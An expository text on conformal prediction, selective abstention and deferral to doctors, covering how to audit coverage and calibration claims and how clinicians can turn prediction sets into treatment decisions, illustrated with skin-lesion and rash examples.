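These tests are conservative. With a limit of 5%, 15 errors in 300 answers would be acceptable, but even a threshold fixed in advance passes the test only with 8 or fewer. Methods in several recent papers try to recover some of the lost answers by guaranteeing only that the selective risk meets the limit on average over calibration samples.

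The proof for conformal sets relies on the fact that raising the threshold can only add labels, so coverage can never fall. It does not apply to an abstaining model, because raising the confidence threshold may remove a right answer and increase the selective risk, for example from 6/300 to 6/299. The observed risk can therefore move up and down as the threshold changes, and a search may choose a threshold where it is low only by chance.

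Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that the possible overshoot depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is added or removed. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among the answers, the estimated correction was only 0.006. Applying it raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above. *Learn then Test* chose a much stricter threshold. Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the calibration data, but there is not yet a proof that this estimate is reliable.

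Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler rule in *LEC*. Each wrong answer in the calibration data adds 1 − α to a total, where α is now the limit on selective risk, and each right answer subtracts α. The rule chooses the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With α = 0.05, it allows up to 14 errors in 300 answers, since 14 − 0.05 × 300 = −1. The paper included a theorem that the rule keeps the selective risk within the limit on average.

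The theorem turned out to be wrong. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the original paper, constructs a population in which the rule fails. With 25 calibration cases and a limit of 20%, the selective risk is 20.8%. The excess is small, but the original rule no longer has a proven guarantee.

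The repaired method starts from a threshold certified as safe, with some margin, on separate data, then loosens it by a limited number of calibration cases. It withholds many answers. On a set of multiple-choice questions with a 20% limit, one language model answered 78% of the questions under the more permissive version of the repair, compared with nearly all of them, at a 16% error rate, under the original rule. On a harder set of trivia questions, two of the four models answered fewer than 6% under the repair. Versions of *Learn then Test* allowed more answers than the repair in 51 of 60 comparisons while providing the stronger kind of guarantee, so the repair's weaker guarantee has not yet shown a clear benefit.

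A limit on selective risk doesn't prevent a model from abstaining almost all the time. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore jointly certifies the selective risk, the answer rate and the overall benefit after subtracting a penalty for abstentions.

### When a prediction set amounts to an abstention

In a yes/no task, such as whether a spot is a melanoma, a prediction set can hold one label, both or neither. A set holds both labels when the case fits both well enough. It rules nothing out, so it amounts to an abstention. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats empty sets as abstentions too. A set is empty when the case fits neither label well enough, perhaps because it is unlike the earlier data.

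Single-label sets do not inherit the error level of the prediction sets. A two-label set is never wrong and an empty set always is, so if coverage is exactly 1 − α,

$$\alpha = P(\text{empty}) + P(\text{single}) \times (\text{error rate among single-label sets}).$$

Suppose α = 0.05, 60% of the sets hold one label and none are empty. All the misses then fall on the single-label sets, so their error rate is 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%. About one in twelve definite answers is therefore wrong, although the display's stated coverage is 95%. If 2% of the sets were empty, the rate would be (0.05 − 0.02)/0.60, or 5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that earlier papers used several different formulas for this rate, and that a model calibrated only once needs a further allowance for chance variation in the calibration sample.

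With more than two labels, a longer set can also omit the true label, so 8.3% becomes an upper limit and the actual rate may be much lower. In the earlier example with seven diagnoses and a 10% error level, the fixed cut-off gave single diagnoses to the 720 patients with clear photographs. The upper limit was 0.10/0.72, or 13.9%, but only 5% of the single diagnoses were wrong because most of the misses were among the dark spots and blurred photographs. The clinic can't work out its model's actual rate from the error level alone.

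A prediction set can contain a single label even when the model is not confident. Suppose the cut-off is 0.18 and a photograph scores 0.30 for mole and 0.17, 0.15, 0.13, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07 for the other diagnoses. The set contains only "mole", although the model gives it a 30% chance. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.90, the model would abstain.

*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) balances producing more single-label sets against keeping the average set small, while preserving the coverage guarantee. If the share of single-label sets rises from 60% to 80%, the ceiling on the error rate among single-label answers falls from 8.3% to 6.25%, which is still above the 5% error level. To limit errors among these answers, the clinic has to certify them directly. It can abstain unless the set has exactly one label, and apply the binomial bound to calibration cases that it did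 not use to build the sets.

A system can also combine abstention with prediction sets. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide whether the model responds to a case and another to set the size of the prediction set. A doctor might then see an abstention for the blurred photograph and "mole or melanoma" for the dark spot.

### Abstaining and handing over

An abstention rule depends only on the model's chance of error. Learned deferral compares the model with the person and gives the person the cases they are expected to judge better. To build a deferral rule, the designer needs records of people's decisions as well as the true labels.

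Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, built an abstention rule for a model that detects whether animals are present in wildlife camera photographs. They searched for the range of model scores in which handing over to volunteers most improved accuracy, subject to a limit on the share of photographs handed over. The model alone was right on 97.2% of the images and an individual volunteer on 96.1%. Picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have reached 99.4%, so the two often failed on different images. The researchers chose to hand over 1% of the images. Their rule is added to an existing model, whereas a method by Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trains one model to both predict and defer.

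The two approaches can treat the same photograph differently. Suppose the clinic also knows how often its doctors diagnose each kind of photograph correctly without the model:

| Photograph | Model right | Doctor right | Abstention, threshold 0.90 | Learned deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 90% | Answers | Answers |
| Dark spot | 66% | 80% | Abstains | Hands over |
| Blurred | 17% | 15% | Abstains | Answers |

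Learned deferral answers the blurred photographs because the doctor would do even worse on them. If the doctors accept every answer and judge the other cases as well as before, answering these photographs gains less than one extra correct diagnosis per 1,000 patients and raises the selective risk from 5% to 9.1%. A rule that makes the best use of the doctor and the model together can therefore display answers that are very likely to be wrong, and can withhold an answer that is 95% certain if the doctor is right 99% of the time.

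Researchers do not always distinguish selective prediction from deferral. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) uses "selective prediction" and "AI deferral" as names for the same thing. But a doctor who sees "the model defers to you" needs to know whether the model's confidence is low or the designer expects the doctor to do better. That expectation can be wrong even if the model's scores are perfect, because it assumes doctors will decide as they did in past records, and experiments show that telling doctors about an abstention can change their decisions.

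## What an outsider can check and what a designer can still steer

The guarantees for sets and abstentions depend on steps an outsider rarely sees, such as the designer fixing the scoring rule before using the calibration data. An auditor can still use a log of displayed sets and later diagnoses to check the stated coverage rate, without seeing the model or its softmax values.

### Auditing a coverage claim

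Suppose a clinic claims 95% coverage, and an auditor wants to catch it if the true figure is 90%. She accepts a 5% chance of failing a clinic whose claim is true, and wants an 80% chance of failing one whose coverage is only 90%. By the normal approximation, she needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05} + 0.842\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10}}{0.95 - 0.90}\right)^2 \approx 150$$

labelled cases, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal values for the 5% and the 80%. Smaller shortfalls are much harder to detect. Telling 95% from 93% takes about 820 cases, and telling it from 94% takes about 3,100.

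A clinic with 95% coverage averages 7.5 misses in 150 cases. Using the approximation, the auditor would fail it at 12 misses, but the exact chance that it has 12 or more is 7.4%. To keep the chance of wrongly failing it under 5%, she has to raise the threshold to 13, which lowers her chance of catching a clinic with 90% coverage to about 75%. She needs about 170 cases to bring that chance back to 80%.

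Passing the check does not prove a clinic's claim. Seven misses in 150 cases is a rate below 5%, but the binomial bound from the previous section shows only, with 95% confidence, that coverage is at least 91%.

The audit also tests the clinic's own threshold, whereas the basic conformal guarantee averages over calibration samples. If many clinics calibrated correctly on 99 photographs each, about 12% of them would reach 13 misses, compared with 4% if every threshold had exactly 95% coverage. The clinic and the auditor should therefore agree beforehand which of the two claims to test. With access to the labelled cases and their scores, an auditor can distinguish an unlucky calibration sample from a programming mistake. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest splitting the pooled cases at random at least 100 times and recalibrating on each split. If the average coverage is clearly off target, the implementation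 is wrong.

An auditor who repeats the test after every patient and stops at the first failure will fail far too many honest clinics. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) constructs bounds that hold simultaneously at all times, so an auditor can repeat the test as often as she likes.

The same arithmetic works for selective risk. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes about 150 answers, which means about 250 patients if the system answers for 60% of them. Stricter limits require more answers, about 790 to distinguish 1% from 2%.

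### When the diagnosis comes late or never

A laboratory report on a removed spot may take a week, while a doctor may need a year of follow-up to confirm that a spot was harmless. An audit that uses only the outcomes received so far would therefore contain too many removed spots. The auditor can avoid this by selecting patients by visit date and waiting until follow-up is complete for all of them.

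Delay also affects methods that adjust the threshold as outcomes come in. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) proves that the long-run miss rate of one such method still approaches its target. But this average doesn't describe coverage at any particular moment, and the paper's bound for a single moment depends on how much conditions shift during the delay.

Missing outcomes are a worse problem. Doctors don't biopsy every spot, and they are more likely to biopsy one if the set lists melanoma. If the set wrongly omits melanoma, the doctor may send the patient home, and the miss never enters the records. Machine learning researchers call this problem selective labels, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects it to what medical researchers have long called verification bias. The core difficulty, which D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation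 of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluators want to improve.

Suppose doctors biopsy 200 of 1,000 patients, and the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 184 of the 200. Coverage is 92% among the biopsied patients, but nobody knows the diagnosis of the other 800, so coverage across all 1,000 could be anywhere from 18.4% to 98.4%.

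To narrow this range, the auditor has to make an assumption about the missing patients. She could split the patients by whether melanoma was in the set:

| Set shown | Patients | Biopsies | Sets with the true diagnosis, among biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes melanoma | 200 | 160 | 152 (95%) |
| Omits melanoma | 800 | 40 | 32 (80%) |

If the biopsies in each row are typical of that row, coverage is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 80% = 83%, well below the apparent 92%. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) develops a more general correction that combines this kind of weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes.

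The assumption may well be false. The doctors may have chosen those 40 patients because they noticed something worrying that they didn't write down, in which case 83% is too low. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible results when decision makers have information that the records lack. Some outcomes can't occur once a decision is made. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to patients whose neurological recovery nobody can observe because of earlier treatment decisions. Those guesses are useful evidence, but an audit based on them compares the model with expert opinion.

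For skin photographs, the clinic can do better by picking 150 patients at random at their first visit and following all of them until the diagnosis is clear, whatever the display showed. This costs money, but it makes the simple calculation valid again.

### Auditing confidence scores

To check a confidence score, the auditor draws a calibration curve, which plots the accuracy of answers against their scores. Softmax values vary continuously, so the auditor has to sort them into bins. If the model gave every answer the same score, such as 0.80, the test would be the same as for coverage.

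Wide bins can hide large calibration errors. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that for any choice of bins there is a population in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. For an ImageNet network, they measured an error of around 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

Narrow bins contain too few cases each. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an example with 5,000 test cases and forecasts whose errors alternate in direction over 50 cycles. With 50 bins, each bin would contain one full cycle and the errors would cancel exactly. An auditor can use at most 303 bins to keep the combined chance of a false alarm and a missed problem at 10%. Kipnis studies forecasts of numerical quantities, but an auditor of a classifier's scores faces the same trade-off.

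Auditing calibration therefore takes more cases than auditing coverage. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that halving the uncertainty in a calibration error takes about eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a single frequency. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Wang estimates that calibration errors below about 0.028 are undetectable, compared with 0.006 for accuracy. Wang also proves that a calibration audit needs true labels, so asking another model whether the scores look reasonable cannot replace them, however capable that model is.

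Probability scores, like sets and abstentions, can have guarantees that outsiders can check. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) shows that a yes/no classifier can have calibrated scores, within a stated margin, for any population from which the cases are independent draws. The designer sorts the calibration data into bins by score and displays the observed frequency of yes cases in each bin. The display can then show only a few different numbers, each of which an auditor can test. The paper also proves that temperature scaling and similar methods cannot have such a guarantee, because their outputs vary continuously.

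This objection is correct. Coverage is easy to audit because it is one average over all patients, and the unhelpful display that showed "78%" beside every answer would be just as easy to audit. Scores in five bins are more informative for the doctor, but an auditor must check each bin separately, which takes more data. Estimating a frequency near 50% to within five points takes about 385 cases, so five such bins could take about 1,900.

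The designer also needs more data to produce binned scores. Kumar and colleagues reduce the amount needed by fitting a smooth correction first and binning its output. But *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that too few bins make the predictions less informative and too many make them less reliable. When the question is yes/no and there is plenty of data, binned scores are at least as honest as prediction sets and usually more useful. Prediction sets are better when there are many possible labels, because the designer still has to estimate only one threshold.

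### A valid set with no information

A display can pass a coverage audit while giving no information about the patient. Suppose the clinic's software ignores the photograph and randomly lists either all seven diagnoses (95% of the time) or none (5%). Its coverage is exactly 95%. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that this holds for each patient, so the rule achieves the case-level coverage that no useful method can guarantee. Auditing patient groups separately would not expose the problem. The software doesn't need to be random. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a fixed cycle of full and empty sets as a baseline, which for a 95% target would be 19 full sets and one empty set.

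An auditor would notice that these sets average 6.65 of the seven diagnoses. But a designer can also make average length look better than it should. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two doctors estimating recovery times for a condition from which 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "zero to four years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients, chosen at random, "zero to five years", and tells the rest that they will recover immediately. Alice's coverage is 60%, and so is Bob's, since 0.75 × 80% = 60%. Bob's intervals average 3.75 years and Alice's average four, so Bob is the better forecaster by the usual measures of coverage and average length.

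Min and colleagues propose running the system several times on the same case, which would expose Bob at once. But a few legitimate methods also use random numbers, including Romano and colleagues' version of adaptive prediction sets, so some variation doesn't prove a trick. The auditor can also compute coverage separately for each set length, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, which would show that Bob's zero-length intervals have no coverage.

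A model that abstains at random on nine questions in ten has the same selective risk as one that answers every question. An auditor should therefore compare the accuracy of the withheld answers with that of the displayed ones.

### What the designer can still choose

Even a valid and informative display leaves the designer a good deal of freedom. With a cut-off of 0.18, the clear photograph produced the set "mole". If the clinic that earns a fee for each lesion its doctors remove lowers the cut-off to 0.03, melanoma appears in the set for all 1,000 patients in the earlier example, and coverage rises to 98%. The clinic's claim of "at least 90%" remains true, as would a claim of 98%.

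| Choice | How it can steer the doctor while the claim stays true | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Error level (α) | A lower α puts melanoma in more sets | When and why the designer chose α; the sets at other levels |
| Conformal score | A penalty on one diagnosis keeps it out of most sets | The scoring formula; coverage for each true diagnosis |
| Calibration data | Unusually hard photographs raise the threshold and lengthen the sets | The source of the cases and any exclusions; coverage far above target |
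| Order of labels | Doctors may take the first diagnosis as the likeliest | The ordering rule; a trial with random order |
| Wording | "Melanoma not excluded" and "probably harmless" can describe the same set | The exact screen text in the log; a trial of other wordings |
| Cases that trigger abstention | The model withholds good answers from chosen patients | The withheld answers and their scores; answer rates by group |

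An auditor can detect only some of these choices from a basic log of sets and diagnoses. The auditor can use the log to compute coverage for melanoma patients, for example, but needs a dated record from before calibration to see that the designer tried six error levels and kept the one that led to the most removals.

Wording can mislead without bad intent, and an auditor who checks only the numbers would miss it. Hullman and colleagues found applied papers that described conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, although the guarantee holds only on average across patients.

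Abstention gives a designer an especially good excuse because caution looks responsible. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. Its model labels them "uncertain" and sends them into a slow, demanding review. The researchers showed that this is practical by training models to give nearly uniform scores to the possible labels for inputs in a chosen region, with slightly more weight on the correct label. The top answer usually stayed correct, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

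A clinic could do the same to 100 patients whose insurers pay badly. Suppose its model is right about 95 of them, but the designer has lowered their scores from 0.95 to 0.60. With a threshold of 0.90, the model abstains on all 100, and the selective risk among its other patients doesn't change. The scores reveal the change, because answers scored 0.60 should be right about 60% of the time, not 95%.

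Rabanser and colleagues' defence checks a reference dataset for this underconfidence. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove the scores came from its deployed model without revealing the model. The check works only if the reference data include enough people like the ones the lender is avoiding. It also can't show whether an honest threshold is fair.

### Deliberately adjusted confidence

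The designer in these examples acts against the reader's interest, but Vodrahalli and colleagues altered confidence scores to make people more accurate. Their participants answered two-choice questions about paintings, photographs of cities, sarcastic comments and people's incomes. Each participant marked an answer and a confidence level on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a marker on the same scale, and could then revise. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

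People changed their response in only about half of the cases. The researchers fitted a model of this behaviour, with one part predicting whether a person would respond to the advice and another predicting by how much. They then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would lead to the best final answers according to the model. If *A* is the advice on the log-odds scale, where 0 means 50%, they displayed

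$$g(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\operatorname{sign}(A)\,(a|A| + b)}}.$$

Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives the original score. Other values change the displayed confidence but never the recommended answer. A positive *b* sets a minimum confidence, so with *b* = 1 even the most doubtful advice appears at 73% or more.

In the main test, 50 new American participants per task saw either the original or the inflated scores. Inflating the scores improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat of two tasks with British participants, it raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The gain across both countries combined was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009).

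These conditions favoured inflating the scores. The advice was more accurate than the participants were on their own, so almost anything that made them follow it more would help. The gains were larger on tasks with better advice. The participants were not experts and got no feedback that might have taught them to discount the scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues call the change a "nudge", but say the method is not yet suitable for practical use.

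An ordinary calibration audit would catch this adjustment if the log contained the displayed scores. If advice shown with a score of 73% is right only 55% of the time, the score is a false statement of how often the advice is right, even if the adjustment was well meant.

### Choosing alpha for the reader

A designer could use the same approach on prediction sets by measuring how people respond to sets at different error levels, then choosing the error level α that makes people's decisions most accurate. Algorithms for this search already exist. The resulting display can be literally true, unlike an inflated score, so it is debatable whether this is manipulation.

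One argument for calling this ordinary design is that someone has to choose α. The coverage levels of 90% and 95% are conventions, and neither is neutral. If doctors do better with shorter sets at 90% than with longer ones at 99%, it seems perverse to insist on the longer ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage may matter less to decision makers than the losses from their decisions, and that designers should account for this.

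It could be called manipulation because the designer is again using a prediction of the reader's behaviour to choose what the reader sees. The designer may then leave out a diagnosis because doctors react badly to it, though the doctor will assume that the model found it unlikely. This comes close to failing the third test of honesty.

The choice of goal can also do harm. Of 100 patients with the dark spot, 66 have a mole and 24 have melanoma. Suppose doctors who see "mole or melanoma" choose between them at random, and so get 33 + 12 = 45 patients right. If the clinic raises the cut-off to 0.30, they see only "mole", accept it, and get 66 right. Coverage across the 1,000 patients falls to 84%, which the clinic can state truthfully. But the doctors now miss all 24 melanomas instead of 12. Choosing α to maximise accuracy gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a needless biopsy, though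 most patients would consider the missed melanoma worse.

The better test is probably whether the effect depends on the reader not knowing about it. If a doctor learns that the software inflates every score, she can subtract the inflation, and the benefit disappears. But she has no reason to read a prediction set differently after learning that the clinic chose 90% because colleagues made fewer serious mistakes at that level. By this test, tuning α is ordinary design if the designer discloses the goal and the method, and the reader shares the goal. Tuning it secretly to sell more removals is manipulation, even though the sets would pass a coverage audit.

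*Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that the usual coverage guarantees treat α as fixed, so a designer who tunes α needs fresh cases for the final calibration. Hullman and colleagues add that the best α in one experiment may not be the best for other doctors or a slightly different decision. A clinic that claims to have chosen α for its doctors' benefit would therefore need to keep checking that they do benefit.

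## How a person can turn a set into a decision

A doctor who sees a valid prediction set still has to choose a treatment. If the display gave her calibrated probabilities, she could calculate which treatment has the lowest expected loss. A set gives her no probabilities for its members, so she has to add a judgment of her own, which can change the treatment she chooses.

### Acting on calibrated probabilities

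Suppose a telehealth doctor sees a photograph of a rash that could be psoriasis, eczema or ringworm, which is a fungal infection. A steroid cream helps the first two but makes ringworm worse. An antifungal cream helps only ringworm. She can also order a laboratory test, but waiting for the result is worse for a patient with ringworm because the infection may spread. The table gives invented scores for how bad each combination of action and condition is.

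| Action | Psoriasis | Eczema | Ringworm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid cream | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Antifungal cream | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Test first | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If a calibrated display shows a 30% chance of ringworm, the steroid cream has an expected loss of 0.30 × 10 = 3.0. The expected loss is 0.70 × 8 = 5.6 for the antifungal cream and 4.6 for the test, so she should prescribe the steroid. Above a 44% chance of ringworm, the antifungal cream has the lowest expected loss.

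She can rely on these averages because about 30 of every 100 patients with this display have ringworm. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes the general result that a person who has only a calibrated forecast and wants the best average outcome can do no better than to act as if the forecast were true. The designer doesn't need to know how bad she considers each outcome. If the patient is a wrestler who could infect a whole team, she can count untreated ringworm as worse and recalculate.

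Taking a model's probabilities at face value requires more than a calibrated score for the top answer. Among patients who get the same full list of probabilities, each diagnosis has to occur at its stated rate. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for this grow exponentially with the number of labels. They also point out that small errors do limited damage, because the expected calibration error puts a loose upper limit on what a person can lose by relying on the scores.

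### One set, three treatments

Now suppose the display shows only "eczema or ringworm", with 95% coverage. Suppose also that 1/2 of patients with such rashes have psoriasis, 1/3 have eczema and 1/6 have ringworm. These prior probabilities come from an example by Hullman and colleagues, in which the set also contains the two less likely of three states.

The doctor might check her own answer against the set. Her best guess beforehand is psoriasis, which the set omits, so she gives it only 5%, the set's error level. She splits the other 95% between eczema and ringworm in proportion to their two-to-one priors, which gives eczema 63% and ringworm 32%.

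A doctor in a hurry might forget the priors and the 5%, and treat the two listed conditions as equally likely. A cautious doctor might not use probabilities. She would look up the largest loss each action could lead to if the set contains the true condition, and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss.

| How the doctor uses the set | Chance of ringworm | Steroid | Antifungal | Test | Choice |
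|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks her own answer against it | 32% | 3.2 | 5.5 | 4.6 | Steroid |
| Splits belief equally within it | 50% | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Antifungal |
| Chooses the best worst case | Not used | 10 | 8 | 6 | Test |

The same set leads to three different treatments, and the display doesn't show which is best on average. To find out, the doctor needs records of what earlier patients with this set turned out to have. Suppose that, of 100 such patients, 55 had eczema, 40 had ringworm and 5 had psoriasis. The steroid cream then has an average loss of 4.0, and the other two treatments have an average loss of 4.8 each.

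The doctor who checked her own answer chose the right cream, but she underestimated the chance of ringworm. She used the set only to rule out conditions, and ignored that a decent model includes ringworm more often when the rash is ringworm. The doctor who split her belief equally would have done better to ignore the set, since the priors alone favor the steroid. Hullman and colleagues make the general point that a person who knows how sets relate to outcomes does at least as well as someone using the priors alone, but a person using one of these simpler strategies may do worse.

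They also note that a doctor who fully understood how photographs relate to diagnoses would learn nothing from the set. Sets can therefore help only people whose knowledge is incomplete, but those people are less able to work out the probabilities within the set.

Sets can still be useful. People in an image-labelling experiment, described in the next section, reported using sets both to check an answer and to narrow their search. In interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians said they would use sets to rule out conditions that make a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in the hospital. When there are a thousand possible labels, a short list also saves a lot of effort, a benefit the cost table leaves out.

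How much a set helps depends on how well the person can choose from it. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes, an expert who is right whenever the set contains the truth and a person who guesses at random from the set. For the dark spot, widening the set from "mole" to "mole or melanoma" lowers the guesser's score from 66 right answers in 100 to 45, as in the previous section, but raises the expert's from 66 to 90. A designer therefore needs some idea of who will read the sets to choose a good error level.

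### When the worst-case rule is optimal

Kiyani and colleagues prove that choosing the best worst case is the optimal way to use a set, under these assumptions:

- The person knows only the set and its marginal coverage.
- The error level is below 50%.
- The person wants the best cost limit that will hold for at least 1 − α of cases, averaged over cases, and does not mind how bad the remaining cases are.
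- The person prepares for the least favorable population that is consistent with the stated coverage.

In the example, the test leads to a loss of at most 6 whenever the set contains the true condition, which happens for at least 95% of patients. No other action guarantees the doctor a lower limit, because coverage alone doesn't rule out that the true condition is always the member of the set that is worst for the action she picks.

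This protection makes the average outcome worse. Whatever the chance of ringworm, one of the two creams does better on average than the test, so a doctor who cares only about averages should never order the test. Whether a doctor should care mainly about averages or about bad outcomes is a value judgment outside the theorem's scope.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that, for a person with this cautious goal, a well-designed set leads to decisions as good as the full probabilities would, but the designer has to build the set around how bad each outcome would be for that person. Suppose the true chances are 94% eczema, 4% ringworm and 2% psoriasis. An ordinary 95% set lists the two most likely conditions, "eczema or ringworm", and the worst-case rule leads to the test. The set "eczema or psoriasis" also contains the truth at least 95% of the time, and it leads to the steroid cream, which is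 the right treatment for 96% of such patients.

That second set is better for the decision but easy to misread. It includes a condition with a 2% chance and omits one with a 4% chance, but most readers would assume that a set lists the most likely answers. A designer who uses such sets should tell doctors how they work.

The worst-case rule can also lead to reckless decisions, because it ignores everything outside the set. Suppose the set for a dark spot is "mole or keratosis". Sending the patient home has a loss of 0 if the set is right and 100 if the spot is melanoma. Removing the spot has a loss of 3 in every case. Under the worst-case rule, the patient is sent home, because the largest loss within the set is 0 for that choice and 3 for removal.

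Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive a rule for people who care about average cost. For each action, they calculate the highest average cost that is consistent with the coverage:

$$\text{cost inside} + \alpha \times \max(\text{cost outside} - \text{cost inside},\, 0),$$

where "cost inside" is the action's highest cost among conditions in the set and "cost outside" is its highest cost among the others. With α = 0.05, sending the patient home scores 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the doctor should remove the spot. If the same two diagnoses came from a 98% set, going home would score 2 and become the better choice. In the rash example, this rule still recommends the test, because psoriasis is never the costliest condition.

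The derivation assumes case-level coverage, which no useful method can guarantee without further assumptions. Under marginal coverage, more than 5% of the patients who get the set "mole or keratosis" might have melanoma. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to ordinary conformal sets anyway, and report that it led to fewer critical mistakes than the worst-case rule in tests that included medical diagnosis. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) adapts the rule to a sequence of decisions.

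An average guarantee can also hide a high failure rate for one treatment. Suppose the worst-case rule recommends a cream for 900 patients and surgery for 100, and the loss exceeds the guaranteed limit for 20 of the cream patients and 30 of the surgery patients. That is 5% of all patients, which the guarantee allows, but 30% of those who have surgery. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each action so that the guarantee holds within each treatment group. This is difficult because changing a threshold changes the sets, which changes who gets which treatment. The method can also produce larger sets or shift borderline patients towards a safe default.

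### When the decision changes the outcome

So far the true answer, such as whether a rash is ringworm, has not depended on the treatment the doctor chooses. She may also want to predict whether the rash will clear within a month, which does depend on the treatment. The model then needs a separate prediction set for each treatment, but the records show only what happened under the treatment each patient received.

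Even if each treatment's sets have 95% coverage, coverage can be lower for the treatment a person chooses. Suppose there are two treatments and 100 patients. For each treatment, the display shows "clears" for five patients whose rash would not clear with it, and "clears or persists" for the other 95, so each treatment's sets are right for 95% of patients. A person following the worst-case rule picks a treatment whose set contains only "clears" whenever there is one. If the two treatments' errors fall on different patients, the person picks a treatment with a wrong set for ten patients, and coverage for the chosen treatment is 90%. With ten treatments, it could fall to 50%.

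*Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) therefore requires coverage for the outcome of whichever treatment the sets lead the person to choose. Zheng and Jin prove that the worst-case rule is again optimal for a cautious person who knows only that this coverage holds. To achieve this coverage, they fix the decision rule on one part of the data, then calibrate the sets on past cases in which the patient received the treatment the rule would have chosen. They give more weight to cases in which that treatment was unlikely, to correct for how doctors chose treatments in the past.

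This coverage guarantee applies to people who follow the rule, so it may not hold if a doctor overrides the rule and picks another treatment. The method also requires the probability that each past patient would get each treatment, which a clinic usually has to estimate. Zheng and Jin tested the method in simulations and on data from an email-marketing experiment, where it did better than existing methods. They did not test it on patients.

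### When the person knows something the model doesn't

The case for acting directly on calibrated probabilities depends on the doctor knowing nothing relevant beyond what the model used. Hullman and colleagues show that when she does know more, a calibrated score can lead her to a worse decision than her own information would.

Suppose 100 patients each have a calibrated 30% chance of ringworm, based on their photographs. The doctor learns from talking to them that 20 have a cat with bald patches, a common sign of ringworm in cats. Of these 20 patients, 14 (70%) have ringworm, compared with 16 (20%) of the other 80. The 30% score is right for the whole group, but too low for the 20 and too high for everyone else. If she prescribes the steroid to everyone, the average loss is 3.0. If she gives the 20 patients the antifungal cream instead, it falls to about 2.1.

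She can do this only if she knows roughly how the cat changes the odds among patients with that score. If her clue were the ring-shaped edge of the rash, the model would probably have used it already, and adjusting the score for it would count it twice. The most useful forecast would combine the model's prediction with the doctor's own and be calibrated given both. To build one, the clinic would have to record what its doctors thought before they saw the display.

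Private information can also change how reliable a prediction set is. Suppose 500 patients get the set "eczema" and 25 of them have ringworm, so the set is right for 95%. If 30 of the 500 own a cat with bald patches, and 15 of those 30 have ringworm, the set is wrong for half of that group. A set has a practical advantage when it lists both eczema and ringworm, because the doctor can use what she knows about the cat to choose between them without contradicting a stated probability. But she should also be ready to consider diagnoses outside the set, and a display showing "95%" may discourage that.

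### How people read the numbers

When the doctor checked her own answer against the set, she multiplied by 0.95, treating the coverage rate as this patient's chance of having one of the listed conditions. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) uses betting to explain why this is a mistake. Someone who states a real 95% probability is offering to take either side of a bet at 19 to 1, and the coverage rate does not justify that offer once the set is visible. For example, an empty set cannot contain the patient's condition, so nobody should bet on it at any odds.

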